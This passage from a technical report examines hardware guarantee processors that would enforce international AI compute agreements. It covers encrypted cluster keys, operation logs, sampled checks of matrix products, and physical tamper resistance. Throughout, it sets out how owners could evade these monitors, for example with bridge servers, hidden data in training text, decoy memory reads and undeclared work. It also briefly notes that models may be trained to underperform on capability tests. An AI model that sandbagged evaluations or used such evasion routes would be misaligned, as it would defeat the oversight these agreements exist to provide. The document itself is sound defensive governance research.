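Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processors set up the cluster's connections themselves, using a protocol called encrypted cluster formation. It combines two kinds of cryptography. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the guarantee processors use it only to hand out symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt and are fast enough for the main flow of data. The protocol has seven steps:

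1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists every device by its unique number and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it has to send data to.
3. It gets the public keys of those devices. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and may set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version, it looks up the keys in a local table.
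4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys they receive. They can also check that each sender has approval.
7. They load the approved keys into the engines on their incoming paths and can then decrypt the data.

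After that, a cable between two chips is useless unless their guarantee processors have exchanged a key. If the graph lets chip A send to chip B but not to chip C, the owner can run a cable from A to C, but C can't decrypt what arrives. B's interlock also rejects anything C sends, because the data fail the authentication check under the keys B has loaded. The guarantee processors can also limit cluster size by withholding keys for a graph with too many devices.

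The choice in step 3 is partly political. An outside authority would have a record of every cluster, and an agreement could require owners to report each one before work starts. Routing approval through a central service would also reduce public-key cryptography. Without that service, the guarantee processors in a cluster of 10,000 chips that all send to one another would have to encrypt session keys almost 100 million times. But Davidad wants the core functions of a flexHEG device to work at a site that no data can leave, which favours the local table.

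Whoever compiles that table decides which chips count as monitored. If an attacker got a false entry into it, an unmonitored chip could join a cluster as though it had a guarantee processor. The manufacturer would normally provide the table, and Nvidia already supports something similar for checking chips that have no internet connection. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that third parties can compare the tables.

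*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers an owner who mixes compliant chips with malicious ones. The malicious chips could exchange data without logging it, and a malicious host CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant chip. The paper's first remedy is for compliant chips to require a certificate from every other chip in the cluster, much as the guarantee processors do when they exchange keys. This remedy protects only the links that have an encryption engine, so interlocks in the NICs of an NVL72 would again leave NVLink and the host links unprotected.

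Petrie and Aarne also list "bridge devices" among the likely attacks, meaning devices that secretly join clusters the owner has declared separate. If the bridge is a monitored chip that appears in two graphs, an authority that receives both graphs can spot the repeated number. But the bridge could be an ordinary server that takes exported results from one cluster and feeds them to the other as new data. That server would appear in no graph, so the guarantee processors can catch it only by controlling what enters the cluster from outside.

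### Shared keys and switches that compute

The protocol gives each sender one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. With a separate key for each pair, the sender would have to encrypt the same message again for every recipient.

The disadvantage is that every recipient holds the same key as the sender. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes this problem for internet broadcasts, where any receiver can use the shared key to impersonate the sender. In a cluster, an attacker who breaks into one node gets the keys of every node that sends to it, and can then read what those nodes send to anyone else and forge messages in their names. Breaking into one enclosure exposes the whole cluster's traffic if all the chips communicate directly with each other, but does limited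 damage if each communicates with only a few others.

Digital signatures would prevent forgery, since only the sender has the private key needed to sign. But according to Perrig and colleagues, symmetric methods are 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient, so signing every message is not feasible at these speeds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender occasionally sign a single fingerprint covering all its recent messages. A forged message would then go unnoticed until the next signature. The receiver also needs every message the signature covers, so one lost packet can make the check fail unless the protocol allows for losses.

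TESLA avoids this problem with timing. The sender authenticates each packet with a key that nobody else has yet, and publishes the key a moment later. Receivers store the packet until the key arrives and then check it. They discard any packet that arrives after its key could have become public, because by then anyone could have forged it. The sender's and receivers' clocks must roughly agree, but a guarantee processor needs a reliable clock anyway. The delay is about one round trip across the network. If a round trip took 20 microseconds, a NIC receiving 50 gigabytes a second would have to store about a megabyte, which is manageable. However, accelerators that wait for one another's results would lose time at every exchange. TESLA also doesn't prevent eavesdropping, because the recipients still share the encryption key.

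A switch that only forwards data doesn't need any keys, but some switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them. Nvidia's SHARP system, for example, can add up the contributions of many accelerators. A switch can't do this with data encrypted by AES-GCM, so it would need its own guarantee processor to decrypt the data, let the switch do the calculation and encrypt the result. Such a switch becomes a node in the graph and part of the trusted computing base.

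In the NVL72, every GPU connects to all 18 NVLink switch chips. If each GPU used a single key for all its connections, every switch chip that did arithmetic would hold the keys of all 72 GPUs. An attacker who compromised one of these chips could then decrypt traffic tapped from the other 17. Separate keys for each connection would limit the attacker to traffic through the compromised chip, and would add little work because the GPU sends different data over each connection.

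### Checking a random sample of blocks

Petrie and Aarne propose the less demanding scheme introduced earlier for links that are too fast to encrypt fully. It mixes genuine authentication codes with dummies, and the sending and receiving devices share a secret random seed that determines which blocks have a genuine code. The receiver checks only its own random selection of the genuine codes, so an attacker can't use a second flexHEG device to find out in advance whether an altered block would pass.

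The hardware must not reveal which blocks carry a genuine code. If the encryption engine ran only when producing one, an attacker could measure its activity and target the other blocks, so the engine would probably have to run all the time. If the device reacted immediately to a failed check, an attacker could also test a block by altering it and watching for a reaction. Petrie and Aarne propose making the reaction partly unpredictable.

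The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the attacker alters. Let p be the probability that a given block has a genuine code and that the receiver checks it. The probability that at least one of k altered blocks gets caught is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the sender authenticates one block in 100 and the receiver checks one in ten of those, p = 0.001. The chance of detecting an attack is then 0.1 per cent if the attacker alters one block, 63 per cent for 1,000 blocks and 99 per cent for about 4,600. The formula applies only if the blocks are chosen independently. Petrie and Aarne would let the hardware skip blocks that come too soon after the last authenticated one, so an attacker who altered blocks in short bursts might be caught less often than this.

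If a block holds a kilobyte, 4,600 blocks hold only 4.6 megabytes. In Rahman's scenarios, one set of updates for a 160-billion-parameter model would take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, even after 150-fold compression. An owner who tried to send updates of that size into the link from unmonitored chips would almost certainly be caught.

The scheme is much weaker against small changes, and altering a single block is enough to falsify a record of how many operations a chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne would therefore mark such blocks as high priority and authenticate all of them. The scheme still cannot detect copying, because a chip can read traffic on the unencrypted link without altering it.

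This is a clear departure from complete mediation, since 999 blocks in 1,000 go unchecked. The scheme relies instead on deterrence, which cryptographers have also studied. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) define a *covert adversary* as one who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, and argue that businesses and governments often behave this way. They consider parties who compute something jointly from private data. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, though the cheating may still succeed.

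The required ε depends on what the cheat stands to lose. An owner who alters 1,000 blocks has, in this example, a 63 per cent chance of being caught. If the owner cares only about the average outcome and would lose the gain on being caught, a further penalty worth 58 per cent of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the owner keeps the gain either way, the penalty has to be 1.58 times the gain. Aumann and Lindell make the same point with the example of a bank robber who may keep the money after being caught.

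Checking a random sample could therefore be enough to enforce a rule against large secret training runs, because breaking the rule would take millions of altered blocks and the other parties would have weeks to respond before the model was finished. Sampling is not enough to protect a model's weights, since a thief only has to copy them once. It also fails against a state that has decided to break an agreement openly, which Petrie and Aarne call an overt adversary, because such a state no longer cares about detection.

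### Counting the operations behind a result

Once the messages between guarantee processors are trustworthy, the processors can use them to enforce a limit on a whole run. Davidad describes two ways to do this. The processors could approve the entire computation in advance, and each would then check that its own accelerator ran its part. Or they could attach to each piece of data a record of the computation that went into it.

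Petrie and Aarne worked out a version of the second method for counting operations. It assumes, without checking, that each interlock has a correct count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. If every interlock recorded half the true number, a run could reach 2×10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^26 without any of the messages looking wrong.

At the start, the operator turns each accelerator off long enough to clear its memory. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero. It also keeps a log with one entry for every source of data that could have influenced its accelerator, including the accelerator itself. Every message to another accelerator begins with a copy of the sender's log. The receiver adds any sources missing from its own log and, for sources it already has, keeps the higher of the two values. The number of operations behind a result is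 the sum of the entries.

Petrie and Aarne use an example to show why a single running total is inadequate. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, so the true total is 3,000.

| Event | A's log | B's log | A's total with a single counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 | 2,000 |
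| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 |

With a single counter, A adds B's reported total of 3,000 to the 2,000 it already has, so A's own work counts twice. Keeping the higher total would give the right answer here, but if A and B worked separately and then combined their results, the total would be 2,000 and would leave out B's work. The log avoids both errors because each source has its own entry.

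The log is small enough to be practical. A session number takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a cluster with a million sources needs about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round up to 30. They estimate that a full record of every operation would grow by a gigabyte a second in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

Accelerators often send one another gigabytes at a time, and a 30-megabyte log adds only 3 per cent to a one-gigabyte message, but it would double a 30-megabyte message. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting intermediate nodes summarise groups of accelerators. Some grouping would be necessary anyway in an NVL72 with interlocks in the NICs, because data from the other 71 GPUs can reach a GPU over NVLink without a log, so its NIC's log could omit nearly all the work done in the rack. The guarantee processors could treat the rack as one source and add together the counts of all 72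 GPUs. The log for a million accelerators would then need only about 14,000 entries, or 0.4 megabytes.

When an accelerator sends a long message, the log goes first and the accelerator keeps working while the rest is sent, so the end of the message could depend on operations missing from the log. Petrie and Aarne would have the sender add an allowance to its own entry in advance, and the interlock would stop the message if the accelerator used up the allowance. A one-gigabyte message takes 20 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes a second, during which a GPU at the rate used earlier performs about 2×10^13 operations. For a million GPUs, the allowances would total 2×10^19, which is negligible next to 10^26. The allowances don't accumulate over time, because receivers keep the highest value for each source rather than adding successive values.

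The interlock also has to hold back incoming data until the outgoing message is finished, so that the data can't influence the message. If data arrive as fast as they are sent, 20 milliseconds' worth is another gigabyte, which is a lot for a NIC to buffer. Shorter messages would need smaller buffers, but each would have to carry the log. With one log entry per rack, a 20-megabyte message would need a 20-megabyte buffer and the log would add 2 per cent, which looks more workable. Accelerators that normally send and receive at the same time would still lose some speed.

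The total includes all the work that *could* have influenced a result, so it is often an overestimate. Even one trivial message from a chip adds all of that chip's past work to the total. An owner who runs unrelated jobs on the same chips would have to clear and restart the chips between jobs, or the counts would keep growing until they exceeded the limit.

The total can also be too low. If a thousand chips each try to write a good chain of reasoning for a model to learn from, and only the one that succeeds sends its result, the log omits the work of the other 999, although the search depended on it. Petrie and Aarne mention this exception but offer no solution.

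When data leave the cluster, the guarantee processor can sign a certificate that includes the full log. If the owner later combines several such results, the session numbers show where their histories overlap, so no work counts twice.

### Outside data entering a run

The reliability of a count that follows the data depends on how it treats data that arrive without a log. A cluster has to accept some data of this kind, such as training text and users' questions. An owner could disguise a half-trained model as a file of training text, load it into a restarted cluster and continue training with the count back at zero. The bridge server described above would do the same between two clusters running side by side.

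Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. In both, the interlock starts by logging the size and digital fingerprint of any outside data. Under the first defence, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling them and checking their sources, and publishes the fingerprints of the files that passed. Anyone can then check that the fingerprints in the log match the auditor's list.

Sampling works well if the forbidden data look different from the rest. The formula for altered blocks applies again, with p as the share of bad records and k as the number of records sampled. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a prover misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, and 3,200 random checks would detect this with a probability of 96 per cent. But if the owner hides a few bits in every document, each sampled document looks normal. A 60-terabyte training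 set with one hidden bit in every hundred would contain 600 gigabytes of hidden data, enough for a 300-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests tracing where the data came from. The owner could show where a sample appears in a large public dataset, name the third party that supplied it, or hand over the program that generated it. None of these is foolproof, since somebody could plant a message in a public dataset or corrupt a supplier.

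The second defence delays the owner by requiring proof that outside data existed some time ago, such as a fingerprint of the data recorded in a public blockchain. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be at least three months old, the owner can still continue a run under a new name, but only after waiting three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting comes to 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. The rule would also prevent honest developers from training on recent data.

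For clusters running side by side, Petrie and Aarne thought a delay of even a few seconds might be enough, because ordinary training exchanges data constantly. Rahman's results make this doubtful, because they show that latency had no significant effect on methods that rarely exchange updates. The 2-gigabyte set of updates in the earlier example takes nearly three minutes to send at 100 megabits a second, so a few more seconds would hardly matter. A limit on the amount of unexplained data would be a better defence, since each exchange would use up another 2 gigabytes of it.

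Such a limit is hardest to set for chips that serve users, because their questions can't wait three months or go to an auditor first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* does not restrict hidden messages in users' inputs. It mentions that a device could reword the questions without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data and log the total so that it can't grow too large. But even at one kilobyte a second, a cluster would take in 7.8 gigabytes in 90 days, about the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight.

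## Checking what the accelerator computed

The 1972 mechanism controlled which named programs could access which named files, using an access matrix with a cell for each pair. A guarantee processor has access only to large arrays of numbers, called tensors, and the kernels that multiply and add them. No tensor carries a label such as "forbidden training". Even with an interlock on every path, somebody still has to work out from the arithmetic whether a computation breaks a rule. The operation count that follows data around a cluster does not help, because it relies on each accelerator's own figure without checking it.

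### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and can respond only by stopping it. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections are monitors of this kind. Such a monitor has a record of only one run and cannot compare it with other runs the program might have made. It has no information about future steps, so it must stop a run as soon as the run breaks the rule, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It must also decide after a finite number of steps.

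The rules a monitor can enforce within these limits are *safety properties*. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Access control is a safety property because the violation is the forbidden access itself. "Nobody waits forever" is not, because however long someone has waited, their turn may still come. A ban on information flowing from x to y is not one either, because whether x influences y depends on what y would have been in other runs, and the monitor observes only one.

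A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds, since stopping the program does not stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguished the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "every request gets a delivery within three minutes", because the only event when the deadline passes is a tick of the clock, which it cannot block. An interlock in a NIC can block a message to another rack, but it can at best observe a multiplication inside the accelerator, unless the guarantee processor can also cut the chip's power or clock.

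A monitor that can do more than stop a program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that hold actions back and insert them later. The program continues as though its actions had taken effect, and the monitor releases them once the whole sequence is valid. Such a monitor can enforce "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit", which is not a safety property. The method fails when the program needs a response from outside, such as a reply to an email that the monitor is holding back. Chips in a training run constantly wait for one another's data, so an interlock could not hold that traffic back for long, but it could delay the export of a finished model from the cluster for days.

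### Four rules for an accelerator

An *endpoint whitelist*, which lets a chip send data only to listed chips, is a safety property. A single message to an unlisted chip violates it, and an interlock can block that message, so the only difficulty is covering every link.

A *compute cap* is also a safety property, since one particular operation takes the total over the limit. If the guarantee processor can halt the chip, it can enforce the cap directly. If it controls only the links, the chip can go over the limit, but the interlock can stop the result from leaving the chip. Either way, the guarantee processor needs a correct count.

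A "no reinforcement learning" rule is much harder to check, though it looks similar. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make each example text more likely. The simplest form of reinforcement learning makes the same adjustment, multiplied by a score, for text the model wrote itself. If the scores are only 0 and 1, the update is identical to ordinary training on the answers that scored 1. The kernels are the same, and only the source of the text differs. Schneider warned about this kind of problem. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if somebody has identified every way to send a message, including those deep in the system. The owner could get around a reinforcement learning ban by generating answers on one cluster, scoring them on an ordinary server and bringing the best ones back as training text.

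The parties could define the forbidden step as training on anything the model's outputs have influenced. That is a rule about information flow, which a monitor can enforce only by applying a stricter rule, for example by treating all data that *might* have come from the model as if it had. The stricter rule would also block developers who use a model to clean up or translate their training text.

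"Evaluations were run properly" means both that the tests took place when required and that the model did its best on them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could require regular capability tests during training and refuse to continue if a model scores above a threshold. A guarantee processor can enforce this if the tests are due after a set number of training steps, because it can block the next step. It could also hold back a finished model until the tests are complete. But a model may have been trained to do badly on tests, and Petrie and colleagues call making evaluations robust to this a very difficult open problem. A record of the test run alone is not enough to determine whether a model did its best, because that depends on what it would have done under other conditions. Petrie and colleagues think a guarantee processor could plausibly confirm that nobody trained the model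 to underperform, though doing this without exposing the developer's methods is also very hard.

| Rule | Does a violation show at a definite point? | What the monitor must be able to block | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint whitelist | Yes, at the first message to an unlisted chip | Outgoing messages | Covering every link |
| Compute cap | Yes, at the operation that passes the limit | Further operations, or release of the result | A correct count |
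| No reinforcement learning | Only after the parties define the forbidden step | Updates to the weights | Tracing where training data came from |
| Evaluations run properly | Yes for a missing or failed test, no for deliberate underperformance | Further training, or release of the model | Whether the model did its best |

### Four ways to find out what ran

Petrie and Aarne describe four methods of checking a workload. The methods differ most in how much they rely on information the accelerator reports about itself.

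With *logging and audit*, the guarantee processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores a digital fingerprint of each. The developer later gives an auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data needed to explain the changes between them. If a hidden job occupied the memory for 1 per cent of the time, 300 random snapshots would have a 95 per cent chance of capturing it at least once. The auditor would still have to recognise the job, and the snapshots would have to be genuine. Because the method also exposes the developer's secrets, Petrie and Aarne suggest storing the logs locally and opening them only after an incident, or releasing them after a delay.

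*Automated scanning* classifies workloads from indirect signs such as power use, memory use and communication patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves once a second. It separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises, which were designed by someone with access to an earlier version of the classifier and were absent from the classifier's training data. Training is hard to hide partly because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model. But all these results assume that the readings are true, and Rahman and Tajdari say that an owner who controls the software could forge them unless the hardware prevents it.

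Using a sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the current drawn by one H200 GPU ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, his classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. This method provides good evidence for checking compliance with a rule against all training on certain chips. It is little help in checking the four rules above, because a power trace does not reveal the total computation used to train a model or the source of its training text.

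An owner can also keep modifying a forbidden workload until the classifier passes it. Keeping the classifier secret would make that harder, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep it secret from a state, and some agreements depend on an open mechanism. They suggest running improved classifiers over old logs, to deter owners who fear that a later version might catch them. They also suggest that a language model running locally could review the logs.

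With a *declared compute graph*, the developer lists the workload's operations and the data each one uses, and the guarantee processor checks this declaration. A static declaration describes the whole job in advance. This suits a fixed calculation, but not a model that sends each token to different parts of the network depending on its content, as many leading models do. Rice's theorem also limits static declarations, because it implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text everything the program will do. A dynamic declaration avoids both problems by listing each operation as it happens.

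Petrie and Aarne consider automated checking of dynamic declarations the most significant breakthrough a research programme could aim for. They estimate that developing a description language and the checks would take about 20 person-years. Their estimate of the record's size looks too low. They assume that a chip runs ten kernels a second, each taking a kilobyte to describe. The matrix product discussed below takes under half a millisecond, so a GPU doing nothing else could finish more than 2,000 a second. At a kilobyte each, its record would grow by about 2 megabytes a second. Training repeats the same sequence of kernels many times, so the record should compress well, but the guarantee processor would still have to handle every entry.

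A *restricted framework* limits developers to a fixed set of functions, much like the 1972 panel's query system. It could leave out the functions that a forbidden workload needs, or require developers to state a model's size before training starts. False alarms would be rare. The guarantee processor would have to reject any kernel from outside the framework, which a NIC cannot do, and the accelerator would have to execute the accepted kernels faithfully. Adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch would be quicker than writing a new framework, but its programmers did not design it to resist attack.

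| Method | What the accelerator must report or do honestly | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and audit | Return its true memory contents for each snapshot | Code, data and model, to an auditor |
| Automated scanning | Report true counters, unless the sensor is outside the chip | Very little |
| Declared compute graph | Return the true inputs and outputs of the operations checked | Little outside the device, if the checks run there |
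| Restricted framework | Run exactly the kernels it receives | Freedom to write arbitrary code |

Declared compute graphs require the least from the accelerator of any approach that produces a record detailed enough for a compute cap. They work only if individual operations can be checked with little overhead.

### Checking one matrix product

Suppose the accelerator reports that it multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, A and B, to get C. Computing the product takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1×10^12. At 2.5×10^15 operations a second, a GPU in the NVL72 needs about 0.44 milliseconds.

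The guarantee processor could repeat the whole multiplication, but a test devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s is far cheaper:

1. Choose a random vector r, a column of 8,192 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two answers are equal.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = C − AB has at least one nonzero entry. When the row containing that entry multiplies r, the entry is added to the total if the matching element of r is 1 and is left out if it is 0. With the other elements of r held fixed, these two cases give different totals, so at most one of them can be zero, and a wrong C passes with probability at most one half. After 20 rounds with fresh vectors, the probability that it passes every round is at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

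Each round needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or 6 × 8,192² operations. This is about 1/2,700 of the work of the full product, so 20 rounds add up to 0.7 per cent. Choosing the elements of r from a larger set reduces the number of rounds needed. According to *Maverick* (2026), which uses the test to check language models, the probability of error in one round is at most one divided by the size of the set, provided that the arithmetic is exact and done in a finite field (for example, whole numbers that wrap around at a prime).

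The check saves less work as B gets narrower. *Maverick* points out that checking a matrix times a single vector takes as much work as redoing the calculation. This matters for chatbots because a model that writes text one token at a time multiplies its weight matrices by one column per user. With 64 users at once, each round of checking takes about 1/64 of the work of computing the product, so 20 rounds take nearly a third.

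Operation counts also understate the test's overhead in practice. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements on three kinds of chip and finds that the overhead falls as the matrices grow. The overhead is higher in 16-bit arithmetic because the chip's matrix units speed up the full product much more than the thin products in the test.

### Why the link forces sampling

A guarantee processor in a NIC would have enough arithmetic capacity for this check. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main processing blocks on a Blackwell GPU, and at the rate above, one block could run 20 rounds in about 0.6 milliseconds. The bottleneck is moving the matrices to the processor. At two bytes per entry, the three matrices take up about 400 megabytes. The newest NIC that Petrie and Aarne mention carries 100 gigabytes a second, so reading them would take about 4 milliseconds, nine times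 as long as the accelerator took to compute the product. The NICs in the NVL72 are half as fast and would need 8 milliseconds.

Smaller matrices make this worse, because the amount of data shrinks more slowly than the amount of arithmetic. With 1,024 rows and columns, reading takes 73 times as long as computing. The link also carries ordinary traffic. If the checks could use 1 per cent of the link's bandwidth, the guarantee processor could test about one large matrix product in 900.

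The guarantee processor could also recompute random entries of every product. Each entry of C depends only on one row of A and one column of B, about 33 kilobytes of data. Using the link's full bandwidth, the processor could check some 1,300 entries of each product in the time the accelerator takes to produce it, or 13 entries using 1 per cent of the bandwidth. An owner who had run a different job and filled C with invented numbers would almost certainly be caught by the first entry checked. If only one entry in 1,000 were wrong, 1,300 checks would find an error with a probability of 73 per cent, and 13 checks with a probability of about 1 per cent. Freivalds' test would catch even a single wrong entry, but only in the products it examined.

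Spot checks suit a compute cap, where cheating means misreporting whole workloads, but they would not reliably find one small change to one matrix product. A guarantee processor in the memory would be better placed to find one. At 8 terabytes a second, reading all three matrices (the two inputs and the result) takes 0.05 milliseconds, or 11 per cent of the time the product takes. However, the matrices may be spread over several memory stacks.

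### Rounding errors

Freivalds' test requires exact equality, but accelerators round their results. Suppose a machine stores three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A GPU adds thousands of terms for each entry of C, in an order that depends on the chip and the software, so an honest recomputation can give slightly different results.

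One solution is to convert everything to whole numbers, for which the test is exact. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that earlier systems did this, but it doesn't work when the GPU also calculates exponentials, as it does in the attention layers of a language model. The alternative is to accept small differences. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) draws the elements of r from a bell curve, so in exact arithmetic the test would almost certainly detect any error. With rounding, detection depends on the size of the error and the precision of the arithmetic.

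The check needs a tolerance for rounding differences. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures the normal discrepancy for each device and number format and sets the tolerance at three times that amount. In one of its tests, a corrupted product differed by more than three times the tolerance, so rounding could not explain the discrepancy. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each type of operation in a neural network.

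A tolerance is enough to show that roughly the right calculation took place, which is all a compute cap requires. But the owner could hide data within that tolerance. If the owner could choose the last bit of every entry in C without failing the test, a single matrix could hold 8 megabytes of hidden data.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removes the tolerance instead. Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on Nvidia GPUs and got bit-identical results when he fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few kernels in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. He also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on a CPU. For one attention block of a small model, it matched all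 71 million intermediate values.

Exact matching requires a full recomputation, so it also depends on sampling. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 sequences from a model with 100 billion active parameters would occupy about three server CPUs for a day, or at least 30 if they had to imitate the GPU's rounding. A verification centre could handle that load, but a chip on a NIC could not. The centre would also need the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this kind of recomputation in a data centre that both sides trust.

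Rounding can also reveal hidden work. When Cankaya added requests to a batch, the last bits of the first request's results usually changed, so an owner who secretly processed extra requests would often leave a trace. The trace vanished when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and some newer kernels are designed to eliminate it. Cankaya tested only inference. Training uses more kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order, though he notes that leading developers already prefer predictable alternatives.

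### False reads and changing data

All these tests assume the guarantee processor has received the real A, B and C. But when a NIC reads HBM by DMA, the GPU's own circuits fetch the data, so whoever controls the GPU's firmware might redirect the NIC's reads to a decoy region of memory, prepared for inspection while the real work goes on elsewhere.

A decoy still has to pass the test, which requires multiplying the matrices being checked. But the owner could wait until the guarantee processor asked for a particular product, compute that one in 0.44 milliseconds, and skip the other 899. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to send a fingerprint of each matrix when it declared the operation, before the guarantee processor chose what to check. The owner would then have to compute every product, because any of them might be sampled. Calculating the fingerprints would take some of the accelerator's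 time.

The owner could also declare the same harmless calculation repeatedly, with genuine matrices each time. To detect this, the guarantee processor would have to trace inputs back to data it had handled itself, such as network messages, and confirm that the output of each operation was the input of the next. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether checks could make falsification harder with every operation, instead of letting an attacker succeed with a single trick, and tracing inputs is one way to approach that question. Tracing works badly for a NIC in an NVL72, which has no record of the inputs that arrive over NVLink.

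Even if the reads return the true contents of memory, the check can be unreliable if the data change between the check and the use, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. During the 4 milliseconds it takes to read three matrices, the accelerator could complete nine more products and would normally reuse the same memory for some of them. A correct computation could then fail the test because C had already changed. A workload meant to deceive the check could also leave a correct product in place until the check ended and then continue with different numbers.

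*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a system in which a small trusted module uses results from an untrusted GPU and can check matrix products with a version of Freivalds' test. The system fixes the matrices before the test and ties the outcome to a ledger entry, so that nobody can have one product verified and use another. The test is optional and was off in every configuration evaluated, so the paper has no measurement of its overhead.

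On an accelerator, freezing would mean blocking writes to the three matrices until the read finished. If the whole chip had to wait 4 milliseconds for one product in 900, it would lose about 1 per cent of its time. The accelerator could instead copy the matrices to a spare area and keep working, but then the guarantee processor would depend on the accelerator to copy them accurately. A lock in the memory controller would be more reliable but need the chip maker's help.

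Some intermediate results never reach HBM, because modern attention kernels combine several matrix products and exponentials in one operation and keep the values in between on the chip. A guarantee processor could recompute samples of the final output. It could instead require the accelerator to write out the intermediate values, but this would use up the memory bandwidth that such kernels save. Petrie and Aarne warn more generally that any internal state the guarantee processor cannot read or trust makes checking difficult.

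### Work that nobody declares

Even if every declared product is correct and every read is true, the accelerator may still have done other, undeclared work. Freivalds' test and recomputation cannot detect this work because they examine only declared operations. The second 1972 requirement, that the check always be invoked, applies here in a new form, since the owner never invoked the check for an undeclared operation.

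The guarantee processor would need to compare the declared work with everything the chip could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical sensors. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results, so the hardware legitimately performs more operations than the model requires. The paper suggests measuring the hardware's total operations and limiting how far they may exceed the declared figure.

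The margin matters because the 13,000 GPUs in the earlier example used only 40 per cent of their capacity to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the owner could use another 10 per cent of that capacity for hidden work, it would add about 2.5×10^25 operations, two and a half times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Hidden work would draw extra power, compete for memory and probably slow the declared job. A verifier who had timed the same job on a trusted machine could look for the delay, but would have to know the job's normal speed to within a few per cent.

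## Keeping the guarantee processor from being altered or removed

All the checks described so far assume that the guarantee processor runs the agreed software and stays attached to its accelerator. The 1972 panel could safely make the equivalent assumption, because the malicious user in Anderson's report sat at a terminal and never touched the machine. An accelerator's owner keeps it in their own building, can take it apart with no time limit, and may be a state with laboratories equipped to do so. The physical protection once provided by the computer room therefore has to be built around the chip, and it has to keep out the chip's owner.

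### Separating the accelerator from its monitor

"Tamper proof" and "always invoked" are separate requirements on a machine behind guards, but for a guarantee processor beside an accelerator, "always invoked" depends on "tamper proof". An owner who can't change anything inside the guarantee processor may still be able to unplug it or wire around it, which would leave it intact and correct but no longer invoked.

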